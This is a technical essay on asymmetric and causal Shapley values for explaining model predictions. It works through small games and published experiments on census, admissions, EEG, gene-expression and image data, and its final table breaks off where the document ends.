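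Here the upstream-first value seems the most sensible of the three, at least for someone deciding whether to remove C. With A in place, removing C raises performance by 0.4. The Shapley value averages this with the case where A is absent and C has nothing to dampen. For someone who can't remove C and is deciding whether to keep A, the useful figure is the downstream-first value, 0.6.

If C amplified A's output to 1.4 instead, the upstream-first value would still give A 1, and C would get 0.4. Under this rule, a component that only modifies an upstream signal gets the whole effect of the modification, whether positive or negative. The same rule gives A nothing in the pure chain under ablation, because A's signal can't reach the output without B. That result is harder to defend, since B only passes the signal on.

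### Larger groups

With three or more players, the sign of a single dividend no longer indicates redundancy or synergy. For example, in a chain of three components, suppose restoring any one is enough. Each pair has a dividend of −1, but the dividend of all three is +1 because the pairs together subtract too much. Whether a player gains or loses credit depends on the total effect of all the dividends it shares with players downstream.

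Suppose that every player in a block U precedes every player in a block V, with no arrows inside U and equal weight on all permitted orders. Compared with the Shapley value, the upstream-first value changes the credit of a player i in U by

−Σ_T d(T)/|T|,

where |T| is the number of players in T, and T runs through the coalitions that contain i and at least one member of V. Player i loses its equal share of each of these dividends and keeps its share of the dividends inside U.

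A simpler test works in some games. If the members of V are moved behind those of U in any order of all the players, each member of U still has the same members of U ahead of it, but no members of V. No member of U can lose from this move if marginal contributions never grow as coalitions grow, and none can gain if marginal contributions never shrink. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) calls games of the second kind by their standard name, convex games. They include every game with no negative dividends. Many games are of neither kind and require calculating the sum.

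The test requires that all of U precede all of V. When the graph has separate branches, an upstream player can lose credit even though redundancy is the only interaction in the game. Let A have one effect, B, and let C have two effects, D and E, with no other arrows. Suppose the game's value is 1 when A or C is present and 0 otherwise, so B, D and E contribute nothing. Of the 20 permitted orders, 12 begin with C and 8 with A. The upstream-first value is therefore 0.6 for C and 0.4 for A, while the Shapley value is 0.5 for each. C gets more only because the graph lists more effects for it. This seems to me a real weakness of giving all permitted orders equal weight, since a user could change the split by adding irrelevant variables to the graph.

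### Does an upstream feature always gain?

In their census experiment, Frye and colleagues put one group of features ahead of the rest. They say that, as a result of this ordering, each feature in the first group gets at least its Shapley value, and gets more only if it predicts a downstream feature that the model uses directly. For this to hold in general, the sum in the formula above could never be positive, but the rule fails in a very small example.

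Suppose the target is the logical AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and the model predicts it perfectly. The value function v(S) is the one Frye and colleagues use for whole datasets. It is the accuracy of guessing the target by drawing from the model's average prediction, given the features in S. Suppose first that the bits are independent and fair. With neither bit known, the target is 0 three quarters of the time, so the accuracy is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. With one bit known, the guess is always right if that bit is 0 and right half the time if it is 1, so the accuracy is 0.75. With both bits known, it is 1.

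The bit in first place gets 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125 and the other gets 0.25, while the Shapley value is 0.1875 for each. So the first bit loses a third of its credit by going first. One could object that independent bits have no causal order. But the loss survives if the first bit has a slight influence on the second. Let the second bit equal the first with probability r:

| r | v with neither bit | v with one bit | Upstream bit | Downstream bit | Shapley, each bit |
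|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 0.55 | 0.601 | 0.753 | 0.151 | 0.248 | 0.199 |
| 0.67 (2/3) | 0.556 | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.80 | 0.520 | 0.840 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

If r = 1/2 + ε, the dividend of the pair is 0.125 − 0.5ε − 1.5ε², which falls to zero at ε = 1/6, or r = 2/3. The upstream bit loses credit when r is below 2/3, because the synergy of the AND outweighs the redundancy between the bits, and gains credit when r is above 2/3, because the redundancy is larger. The remark therefore does not follow from the ordering alone, though it may well be true of the census data, where many features overlap.

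The result also depends on the scale of v. For a single prediction with independent bits that both equal 1, the probability that the target is 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1 as the bits become known, so the first bit adds 0.25 and the second adds 0.5. If v is the base-2 logarithm of that probability, each bit adds 1 and the order makes no difference. If the bits are dependent, the upstream bit adds 1 on the logarithmic scale and the downstream bit adds log₂(1/r). The upstream bit then gains credit when r exceeds 1/2, but on the probability scale it gains credit only when r exceeds 2/3.

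A positive dividend does not settle whether two inputs act jointly, because the answer can depend on the decomposition. When value is measured as information, each input to an AND of two independent bits provides 0.311 bits alone and the two provide 0.811 bits together, which leaves a dividend of 0.189 bits. Ay and colleagues use a different decomposition, which assigns 0.406 bits to each input and nothing to the pair. They reason that knowing how each input relates to the target, and how the inputs relate to each other, is enough to infer the full joint distribution.

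### Totals for whole blocks

Individual credits can be hard to predict, but the totals for blocks follow a simple rule. If all of block U precedes all of block V, then in every permitted order the coalition grows from nothing to U and then from U to everyone. The intermediate values cancel when one adds up the contributions within a block, so

- U's total is v(U) − v(∅);
- V's total is v(N) − v(U).

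U receives the dividends that involve only its own members, and V receives every dividend that involves at least one of its members.

Arrows within a block, or unequal weights on the orders of its members, redistribute credit inside the block without changing its total. The individual weights of Lee and colleagues therefore cannot move credit between blocks when the graph consists of strict layers. With more than two layers, each layer's total is the increase in v from adding that layer to all the layers before it.

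If A comes before both B and C in the 25-point game, A gets 7 and the other two share 18. If A comes after both, it gets 2 and they share 23. A gets 5 less when it comes last because all the dividends it shares with B, C or both add up to −5.

Under this rule, adding or removing downstream players doesn't change U's total as long as v(U) stays the same. Under the Shapley value, U's total would generally change. This stability is useful for measuring how much the upstream players reveal by themselves, but it also means that U's total leaves out how much they help the downstream players.

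### What each order leaves out

The upstream-first value uses only ancestor-closed coalitions, so with an arrow from A to B it never uses v(B) and depends on d(B) and d(AB) only through their sum. In the 25-point game that sum is 11 + 0, but the credits would be the same if B achieved nothing alone and gained 11 from working with A, as long as the values of the ancestor-closed coalitions stayed the same. The upstream-first value cannot distinguish a downstream player that contributes on its own from one that depends on its cause. The downstream-first value never uses v(A), so it likewise cannot distinguish an upstream player that contributes on its own from one that depends on its effect.

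With two players, reporting both the upstream-first and downstream-first values distinguishes all four extreme games. A's upstream-first credit minus its downstream-first credit equals −d(AB). The Shapley value alone does not distinguish all four, because it gives each player one half whether both are needed or either is enough.

With three players, even both reports may not be enough to tell a useful upstream player from a useless one. Ay and colleagues describe a target bit with three inputs, where no single input gives any information about the target but any two determine it. Let A come before B and C. A adds nothing if it joins first, because one input alone gives no information, or if it joins last, because B and C have already determined the target. In both cases B and C get 1/2 each, the same credits as in a game where B and C are both needed and A is useless. A contributes only when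 it joins second, and neither report includes an order where it does. The Shapley value includes those orders and gives each input 1/3.

The dividends keep this information. In the any-two-of-three game, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the full group has −2. In the game with a useless A, the only nonzero dividend is 1, for the pair BC. An analyst could report the dividends directly, but their number doubles with every added player.

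One can also choose a recipient for each dividend without using orders. Derks, Haller and Peters (2000), in *The selectope for cooperative games*, study the payoffs that result from all such choices and their mixtures. In the any-two-of-three game, one could give the dividend of AB to B, that of AC to C, and that of the full group to A, which leaves A with a credit of −2 although no player ever lowers the value. No order of joining can produce this, because the last player to join is also the last of each pair it belongs to, so it would receive both pair dividends along with the −2. Kroupa and colleagues show that choices with this kind of consistency correspond one to one with the permitted orders. They also find that splitting each dividend equally among its most downstream members, which seems simpler than counting orders, can give a player negative credit in a game where adding players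 never lowers the value.

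## Tests on data whose causal graph is known

The conditional value function is based on observation, since it averages the model's output over cases that share the known features. A causal claim is about intervention, meaning what the output would be if someone set those features and let everything else respond. The two can differ. For example, a cold day is evidence of winter, but chilling the air doesn't change the date. We can't tell what credit measures from the size and direction of a shift in it. But when researchers know the causal graph, usually because they wrote the equations that generated the data, they can check whether putting causes first turns credit based on observation into credit based on intervention.

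### When observing and setting agree

The two agree if the graph contains every arrow among the features and no unrecorded variable influences two of them. The probability of any combination of feature values is then a product with one factor per feature:

p(x) = Π_j p(x_j | parents of j).

Suppose an experimenter sets the features in a coalition S. Their usual causes no longer affect them, so their factors drop out. The other features still respond to their parents as before, so their factors stay:

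p(rest | do(S)) = Π_{j∉S} p(x_j | parents of j).

The notation do(S) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference and means that someone has set the features in S.

Now suppose someone only observes the features in S. The distribution of the remaining features is then p(x) divided by the probability of the observed values. If S is ancestor-closed, no member of S has a parent outside S, so the product of the remaining features' factors sums to 1 over their values, and the probability of the observed values is the product of the factors of S. Dividing cancels the factors of S and leaves the same product as the intervention.

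Every coalition that forms in a permitted order is ancestor-closed, so the upstream-first value is the same whether v is based on observing features or on setting them. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Causal Shapley Values* as a corollary of a more general formula.

This result strongly favours the upstream-first value. In each permitted order, a feature's credit is its total effect, which is the change in the average output when someone sets that feature, with earlier features already set and later ones free to change in response. This is an effect on the model's prediction, which is not always an effect on the outcome being predicted.

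### Hidden causes, partial orders and reversed orders

The equality fails when two features have a hidden common cause. Suppose a gene causes an early symptom, X₁, and a late one, X₂. Half of all people have the gene and both symptoms, and the other half have none of the three. A model outputs 1 if X₂ is present and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms, observing X₁ raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, so a user who orders the symptoms by time would give a credit of 0.5 to X₁ and 0 to X₂. But inducing X₁ artificially would leave the average at 0.5, so under intervention X₁ gets 0 and X₂ gets 0.5. Although the time order is correct, X₁ gets credit in the first case only because the gene causes both symptoms.

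An incomplete order can do the same even without a hidden variable. If a user knows that A precedes B but not that C causes A, some of the orders they allow will put A before C. The coalition {A} is missing an ancestor in those orders, so A gets credit for the information it carries about C. But if the user can divide the features into ordered blocks, and knows that no feature in a later block influences one in an earlier block, the coalition at each boundary between blocks is ancestor-closed whatever the arrows inside the blocks. Each block's total credit is then still a causal effect, even if the credit given to each feature within the block is not.

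Downstream-first orders fail by design because they add effects before their causes. If a model uses only X₁, and X₂ is an effect of X₁, then X₂ is added first and receives credit for the information it carries about X₁, even though setting X₂ would not change X₁ or the prediction.

### Changing the value function

Heskes and colleagues instead bring in causal knowledge through the value function. They define v(S) as the model's average output when an intervention sets the features in S. Their causal Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to v, with all orders weighted equally. In their view, the choice between observing and setting features is independent of the choice of orders, so an interventional value function can be used with or without a causal order.

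They compare the combinations on the linear model f = βx₂, which has two features but uses only the second. Both features have mean zero, and the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. In their example, X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature and the model predicts bike rentals, so the graph is a chain from season through temperature to rentals.

Under the marginal value function, the season gets 0 in both orders because the model doesn't use it, and the temperature gets βx₂. Under the conditional value function, knowing the season moves the average output from 0 to βαx₁. The season gets all of this change if it joins first and none if it joins after the temperature, so its credit is βαx₁ under the upstream-first value and half that under the Shapley value. The interventional value function gives the same two results, because setting the season changes the expected temperature by the same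 amount as observing it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each degree adds 100 rentals, winter days are on average 8 degrees colder than the yearly mean, and today is a winter day only 2 degrees colder than that mean. The prediction is 200 rentals below average. The marginal value function assigns the whole −200 to the temperature. The upstream-first value gives −800 to the season and +600 to the temperature, because the day is warm for winter. Averaging over both orders gives −400 to the season and +200 to the temperature.

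Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version as the right way to drop a feature. If the question is only about the algorithm, it is correct to give an unused input zero credit. Heskes and colleagues reply that the marginal version gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter, although 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter.

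If the model uses both features, f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the average over all orders depends on whether features are observed or set. Observing the temperature first gives information about the season, and the temperature receives half the credit for that information. It receives none of this credit when it is set, because setting the temperature gives no information about the season. In the upstream-first value, the season always comes before the temperature, so the season receives β₁x₁ + β₂αx₁ whether features are observed or set.

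### Forks, confounders and cycles

Other causal structures can produce the same correlation between X₁ and X₂. Heskes and colleagues keep the data distribution and the model fixed and change only the graph. In the fork, the season (X₂) influences the temperature (X₁), and a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone. In the confounder case, a hidden variable such as a genetic predisposition causes both obesity (X₁) and sleep apnoea (X₂), and a model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone. In the cycle, obesity and apnoea influence each other. The table shows the credit of X₁, the feature the model ignores, as a share of βαx₁.

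| Causal structure | Marginal, any order | Conditional, all orders | Conditional, upstream-first | Interventional, all orders | Interventional, upstream-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X₁ → X₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fork, X₂ → X₁ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confounder | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The conditional Shapley value is the same in every row because it depends only on the data distribution and the model. In the fork, a causal order is enough to correct it. Season joins first and gets all the credit, and temperature gets none, which is right if changing the temperature has no effect on the season. In the confounder case, a causal order doesn't help because no arrow connects the two features. The conditional upstream-first value gives obesity half the credit for a correlation it did not cause, the same share it gives obesity in the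 cycle, where obesity does affect apnoea.

To separate these two cases, Heskes and colleagues ask the user for an ordered list of groups and, for each group, a judgement about whether its internal correlations come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. When their procedure fills in the unknown members of a group, it uses the known members of that group only if the influence is mutual. The equality with the conditional upstream-first value holds when the influence is mutual in every group. Without these judgements, the user can't tell which row of the table applies.

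They also tried the method on real bike rental data from Washington, D.C., ordering the variables with a trend variable first, then two seasonal variables, then four weather variables. The upstream-first values were almost identical under observation and intervention. The proof implies this result if their assumptions hold, but the result does not test those assumptions, because they calculated the effects of interventions from a fitted distribution instead of measuring the effects of real ones.

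### Is one order better than all of them?

An interventional v already contains the causal direction, which weakens the case for a causal order. Heskes and colleagues therefore say that one can use causal knowledge without giving up symmetry. They think the choice between the symmetric and asymmetric versions depends on context, and cite accounts of human judgement that support each. On one account, people judge causes by running through different scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orders. On another, people who consider a chain of events in time mainly credit or blame the root cause.

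In the bike data, they compare 10 October and 3 December 2012, two days at about 13 degrees with predicted rentals of 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal values attribute both predictions mostly to temperature, while upstream-first values credit the season heavily. They find the symmetric causal values most natural because these credit both temperature and season. This is only their impression, and they call for user studies to check whether practitioners agree.

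Their stronger argument concerns arrows of zero strength. Suppose a network computes the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂. Its average output is 1/2, so when it outputs 1, the Shapley value gives each bit 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂ changes nothing about the data or the network, but it changes the upstream-first values to 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. The symmetric causal values stay at 1/4 each.

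Heskes and colleagues varied the strength of the link and trained networks in 100 runs per setting, with 100 data points in each run. The jump at zero strength also appears in the trained networks. With so few data points, a weak link is hard to distinguish from no link, so deciding whether there is a link may change the credits completely, even though the data can barely inform that decision.

The objection is serious, but it applies only when the features interact. By the rule for pairs, the arrow moves half of their interaction dividend from one feature to the other. For the exclusive-or this dividend is 1/2, so 1/4 moves. In a linear model with independent features the dividend is zero, so a zero-strength arrow moves nothing. The zero for X₁ is also accurate as a causal effect, because setting X₁ alone leaves the average output at 1/2, but it does not mean that X₁ is irrelevant to the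 output.

### An admissions test that puts the effect first

Frye and colleagues tested a causal order on synthetic university admissions data, where they could decide in advance whether the process was fair. Half the applicants are women and half are men. Women apply to department 1 with probability 0.8 and men with probability 0.2. Every applicant's test score is drawn from the same normal distribution.

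In the fair data, admission depends only on the score and the department. In the unfair data, it also depends on a referral that two thirds of men and one third of women receive. The dataset omits the referral, so an auditor sees only gender, department and score. Overall, the fair process admits 62% of men and 38% of women, and the unfair process admits 64% and 36%. These rates are too similar to reveal which process is unfair.

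The researchers trained a small neural network on each dataset, and the networks reached test accuracies of 73.6% and 73.2%. They then averaged over the orders in which department joins before gender, leaving the score free to join anywhere. This reverses the causal order, since gender influences the choice of department, but it suits the auditor described earlier, who accepts department choice as a legitimate influence. Gender's credit was close to zero in the fair data and clearly above zero in the unfair data. Symmetric Shapley values can't make this distinction, because they generally give gender some credit in both.

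The published details contain a slip. According to the text, department 1 is the more competitive one, but the equation in the appendix gives the probability of admission in the fair data as

sigmoid(score + 2·department − 1),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Department 1 would then admit about 70% of its applicants and department 0 about 30%. Women would have the higher overall rate, 62% against 38%. In the unfair data the printed equation would also put women ahead, by about 55% to 45%. Reversing the signs of both the department term and the constant would restore the reported rates in the fair data. The slip doesn't affect the logic of the test, because gender adds nothing in the fair data once the department is known, whichever department is harder to enter.

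For the same reason, the result could mostly be predicted in advance. In the fair data, admission is independent of gender given the department, and the score is independent of both, so a perfect predictor would give gender exactly zero credit in every order used. In the unfair data, gender helps to predict the missing referral, so it has to receive credit. The experiment shows that the estimates come out right with trained networks and sampled averages. Frye and colleagues describe the test as unambiguous, but it does not establish that non-zero credit always means discrimination.

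Suppose, for example, that half of all women and half of all men are well prepared. All the women and the well-prepared men apply to department 1, and the other men apply to department 0. Both departments admit exactly the well-prepared applicants, without looking at gender. Department 1 therefore admits every man who applies and half the women. If preparation is not among the recorded features, gender helps predict admission once the department is known, so it receives credit although nobody discriminated. The department is a collider, a variable with two arrows into it, here from gender and from preparation. Gender and preparation are independent, but learning the department creates a correlation between them.

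Letting the score take any position in the order can also hide discrimination. Suppose gender influenced the score and the score influenced admission. Gender would receive credit for this path in only one of the three permitted orders, the one that adds gender before the score. An auditor who regards the path as unfair should place gender between the department and the score.

### Breakfast and blood glucose

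Colliders are the main subject of Martin and Haufe, whose breakfast example appeared earlier as a case where a causal order helps. Their equation for the glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise.

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider.

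One patient has a carbohydrate intake of 100 and a reading of 140. Knowing only the reading raises the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to 0.61. But after a breakfast with that much carbohydrate, a typical reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so the probability falls to 0.02 when both features are known. The credits below, calculated from the equation and rounded, show how four methods divide this change.

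| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, conditional | −0.30 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| Causal Shapley value, all orders | −0.35 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Upstream-first value | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| cc-Shapley value | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The Shapley value gives breakfast a large negative credit because in one of the two orders breakfast comes after glucose and explains away the high reading. In simulations, Martin and Haufe found that the causal Shapley values of Heskes and co-authors have the same problem. Intervening on the inputs doesn't help, because the v used for those values measures effects on the model's output. If someone fixes the glucose input at 140 and raises the carbohydrate input, that output falls. The negative credit therefore describes the model correctly, but it makes no sense as a claim about how breakfast affects the risk of diabetes.

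The upstream-first value for breakfast is again zero, because breakfast joins before glucose. Glucose gets −0.13, which is sensible because, after such a breakfast, a reading of 140 is closer to the 125 typical of people without diabetes than to the 165 typical of people with it.

Martin and Haufe propose a different remedy, the causal context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley. It keeps the Shapley weights but treats the feature under study differently from the others. In each coalition, one observes the feature under study and sets the rest. The contribution of X to S is

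E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where Y is the target and E[…] is its expected value. Setting glucose cuts its link to diabetes and breakfast, so breakfast no longer explains anything away. In general, a feature with no open path to the target, such as breakfast, receives exactly zero.

The method treats each feature differently when that feature is the one under study, so the contributions no longer come from a single game. As a result, the method loses efficiency, and the credits need not add up to the change in the prediction. For the patient above, they add up to +0.17, although the probability of diabetes fell by 0.13. The credit for glucose is positive because it averages what the reading implies when breakfast is left out and what it implies when breakfast is included. The upstream-first value would better serve a user who wants an account of this particular prediction.

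In another synthetic example from the same paper, body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two blood measurements. Ordinary Shapley values give a high BMI negative credit, as if it protected against the disease, but cc-Shapley gives it positive credit. The upstream-first value would give BMI the same credit as cc-Shapley, because BMI comes first and both methods then count only the information BMI provides by itself. A BMI of 35 raises the probability of diabetes from about 0.13 to 0.27.

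Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and a target. They compared one feature's coefficient as the only predictor with its coefficient after adding a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it left the coefficient nearly unchanged. An experiment on protein measurements with a published causal graph gave similar results, although they evaluated it on data simulated from a model fitted to that graph. These experiments support the diagnosis of collider bias, but they didn't test the upstream-first value.

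### When the target causes the features

The objection that Martin and Haufe raise against asymmetric values concerns mediation. As described earlier, X gets credit in the chain X → M → Y and none in the chain Y → M → X. Numbers make the conflict sharper. Let all three variables be 0 or 1, let the first in the chain be a fair coin flip, and let each later variable copy the one before it with probability 0.9. The two chains then produce exactly the same data. If X and M are both 1, the credits of X are:

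| Method | X → M → Y | Y → M → X |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Upstream-first value | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| cc-Shapley value | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In both chains, knowing X alone raises the probability that Y is 1 from 0.5 to 0.82, and X adds nothing once M is known. The upstream-first value credits X for this increase in one chain and gives it no credit in the other. This difference is hard to justify for someone who wants to know how informative X is about Y.

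It makes sense, however, as a difference in effects on the prediction. The best predictor uses only M. Setting X changes M, and therefore the prediction, in the first chain, but changes neither in the reversed chain. The upstream-first value is right for both chains, and seems inconsistent only if its credits are read as statements about Y.

This reading also fails for M, which gets 0.40 in the reversed chain although changing M would not change Y. A method that counted only causal effects on the target would give both features zero. Martin and Haufe point out that an existing method, do-Shapley, does this in the breakfast example, where neither carbohydrates nor the glucose reading causes diabetes. That answer is correct but gives a doctor little help in making a diagnosis.

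When the target causes the features, asymmetric Shapley values can't always be read even as effects on the prediction. That reading holds in the reversed chain and the breakfast example because the target directly influences only one feature. If a disease directly causes two symptoms and a model predicts the disease from them, the disease is a hidden common cause, like the gene in the earlier example, and the symptom that comes first receives credit for an effect it does not have. This problem is likely whenever someone diagnoses a disease from several of its symptoms, even if the causal graph is correct and every symptom is recorded.

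## Results on census, medical and training data

The true causal effects in real data are unknown, so the experiments below can show where credit goes when causes come first, but can't establish that this credit is correct. Researchers can still check some of the credits as measures of predictive power.

### Sex and income

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network is right for 84.7% of people in the test set, while always guessing the lower income would be right for about 76%. The researchers put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include marital status, occupation, hours worked and "relationship", a person's role in the household. They assumed no order within either group. Of all possible orders of the twelve features, one in 495 puts those four first.

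With the marginal value function, averaged over all feature orders, marital status gets more credit than relationship because the network depends on it more directly. With the conditional value function, again averaged over all orders, the two get equal credit because each can largely be inferred from the other. Sex gets relatively little. When the four background features come first, sex gets the most credit of the twelve features, about 3% of accuracy.

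Accuracy here means the chance of getting the correct label when it is drawn at random using the network's probabilities, as in the earlier AND example. One NeurIPS reviewer of Frye and colleagues' paper found its explanation of this measure confusing. With no features known, this accuracy is about 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635. If the network's probabilities are well calibrated, this accuracy with all features known can't exceed the network's ordinary accuracy of 84.7%. The twelve features therefore together add at most 21 percentage points, and the three points for sex are at least about a seventh of the total.

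Suppose a feature splits people into two equal groups, and the chance of a high income differs by Δ between them. Knowing a person's group then raises this kind of accuracy by Δ²/2. A rise of three points requires a gap of about 24 points, such as 12% in one group and 36% in the other.

None of this shows that the network uses sex. Frye and colleagues attribute the large credit to the information sex gives about marital status, relationship, occupation and hours. Sex could receive much the same credit in a network that ignored it and relied on those four features. Another reviewer raised a related worry, that the asymmetric values would favour a cause over its effect even if the model treated the two as equally important. The reply from Frye and colleagues satisfied this reviewer about what the method explains, but not about why the explanation is better.

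The first reviewer also objected that sex comes first here, while gender comes after department in the admissions experiment, and that readers can't tell when to use which order. As with the admissions auditor, the choice depends on the question. The credit for sex in the census experiment covers every route by which sex predicts income, and adding occupation and hours before sex would probably make it much smaller.

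### One second of brain activity

The second experiment uses electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. Each recording lasts one second and has 178 time steps. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a seizure is either present throughout a recording or absent from it. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads the time steps in order, to tell these two cases apart. It classified 98.3% of test recordings correctly, compared with about 80% for always guessing the more common case.

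Only one ordering of the time steps is chronological. With that ordering, the asymmetric credits fall about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, or a seventh of a second, while the symmetric credits vary by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, as Frye and colleagues point out, so no part of it is systematically more predictive than another. The first 25 steps get the credit because they come first and the later ones add little. Reversing the order would presumably give the credit to the last steps instead. One reviewer of their paper therefore doubted that the result supports using asymmetric values for time series, and would have preferred to see credits for individual recordings next to the places where seizures occur. Another reviewer understood why credit moved to the earlier steps, but not why this made a better explanation.

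Another problem is that the comparison changes both the order and the value function. The symmetric credits use the marginal value function, while the asymmetric ones use the conditional. The marginal version ignores how well one step predicts the next, so some of the contrast may come from the value function rather than the order. Computing symmetric credits with the conditional value function would have separated the two effects.

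This experiment includes a check that the census experiment lacks. With a single order, the credits of the first t steps add up to the network's accuracy from those steps alone, minus the baseline. Frye and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each t, using only the first t steps, and repeated this five times. The classifiers' accuracies closely match the running totals of the credits.

The match is expected in the ideal case. The best possible network outputs the probability of a seizure given the whole recording. Averaging this output over everything that might follow the first t steps gives the probability of a seizure given those steps, which is also what the best classifier trained on them alone would output. The check therefore tests how close the network and the procedure for filling in missing steps are to ideal. It confirms that the credits measure predictive content but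 not that the order is causal, because the same argument works for the steps in reverse, or for symptoms that predict the disease causing them.

The match also requires the separate classifiers to be flexible enough. In a simulation by van de Wiel and colleagues, a gene influences disease state, and the outcome depends on the square of disease state. A model refitted without disease state was linear in the gene, so it could not represent the gene's curved effect. Averaging the full model's output over the unknown disease state recovered the curve.

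Frye and colleagues suggest using the running totals to select features, since they predict how much dropping the later features would reduce accuracy. A reviewer replied that training one model on the chosen features may well take less compute than calculating credits for every example, and saw little purpose in discarding the end of an EEG.

### Genes, tumour stage and relapse

Medical researchers often add genomic data to a model that already contains clinical variables, find that the predictions hardly improve, and conclude that the genes don't matter. In their gene-expression study, van de Wiel and colleagues argue that this conclusion can be premature. Genes and clinical variables overlap, so the clinical variables make up for the genes when the genes are removed. The genes may also affect the outcome through the disease state, so van de Wiel and colleagues put them first in the causal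 order.

Their data cover 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 676 served for training and 169 for testing. The disease state is the tumour stage, from I to IV. The genomic data consist of three players:

- the expression levels of the 500 most variable genes, which join as a single group
- an established molecular subtype with four categories
- a prediction of the tumour stage that a random forest makes from the gene expression.

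With gender, age and tumour site included, there are seven players, and only 72 of the 128 coalitions are ancestor-closed. The credit for "the genes" is the sum of the three genomic players' credits.

Even with 500 measurements treated as one player, the researchers have to fill in the missing values when the group is absent. They summarise each patient's gene expression in ten numbers, which capture about half of the variation. They draw ten values that fit the known features, then insert the full gene profile of the patient whose numbers are closest to those values. Using 20 numbers, or all 21,292 genes, did not change the results much.

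Performance is measured by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients for which a model correctly predicts who relapses first. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model, a random forest adapted to mixed data, scores 0.754, so the players' Shapley values add up to the difference, 0.254. The other two models are a decision tree with a regression in each leaf and a purely linear regression.

| Model (C-index) | Genes, Shapley | Genes, upstream-first | Stage, Shapley | Stage, upstream-first |
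|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (0.754) | 0.130 | 0.173 | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Tree with regressions (0.747) | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| Linear regression (0.71) | 0.075 | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.058 |

In all three models, the causal order moves credit from the stage to the genes. In the linear model, it also reverses their ranking. In the random forest, the genes gain 0.043 but the stage loses only 0.029. The rest comes from the background variables, mostly age. Background variables can appear anywhere in the order, but genes that must come before the stage also tend to come before these variables.

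More than half of the genes' gain goes to the predicted stage, whose credit rises from 0.025 to 0.048. The credit of the 500 expression levels rises only from 0.076 to 0.082. The predicted stage is a legitimate summary of the genes, but the researchers built it to resemble the variable that follows it in the causal order, so that order can raise its credit the most.

The traditional test, which retrains the model without the genomic data, gives the genes much less credit. The retrained random forest scores 0.731, so the genes add 0.023, or 9% of the model's advantage over guessing. The Shapley value gives them 51% and the upstream-first value gives them 68%. Most of the gap between 9% and 68% therefore comes from averaging over feature orders, and less than a third comes from putting the genes before the stage.

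The traditional test in effect credits a variable for what it adds when it joins last. Sometimes this is the right credit, so Van de Wiel and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the impression of modest importance misleading. A doctor who already knows the stage and is deciding whether to order a genomic test needs to know what the test would add. The relevant figure is then 0.023, or a fall from 0.789 to 0.737 on the study's other measure, which concerns relapse within five years. The figure of 0.173 is for someone who asks how much the genes reveal about relapse, including through the stage.

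The researchers also plotted the genes' credit for each test patient against the patient's actual stage. The credit varies with stage under both rules, but much more clearly under the upstream-first value (p = 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, against 1.4 × 10⁻³). They take this as a sign that the asymmetric values capture more of the effect that runs through the stage. But the same pattern would appear if the stage influenced the genes' expression, since putting the genes first credits them for any information they carry about the stage. This is plausible because the data measure gene expression in tumours, which can change as a tumour advances. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the credits causally without further assumptions.

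### Originals, copies and wrong labels

In the image experiments of Lee and colleagues, the players are training examples, and the researchers know the order because they made the copies. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Eight imaginary providers each supply 100 images. One supplies originals, and a second supplies altered versions of them, for example rotated or blurred. Four supply images from generative models, half from a model trained on the originals and half from one trained on the altered versions. A copier duplicates 50 originals and 50 altered images. The last provider does the same but attaches wrong labels.

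Each image must join the coalition after the images it derives from. A coalition's value is the test accuracy of a classifier that labels a new image using the 20 most similar training images. The table gives each provider's total credit, with the four generative providers combined. The "weighted" columns keep this ordering rule but add individual weights, which tend to place the altered images later and the two kinds of copies later still.

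| Provider | MNIST, Shapley | MNIST, upstream-first | MNIST, weighted | CIFAR-10, Shapley | CIFAR-10, upstream-first | CIFAR-10, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.096 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.094 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Altered images | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.055 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
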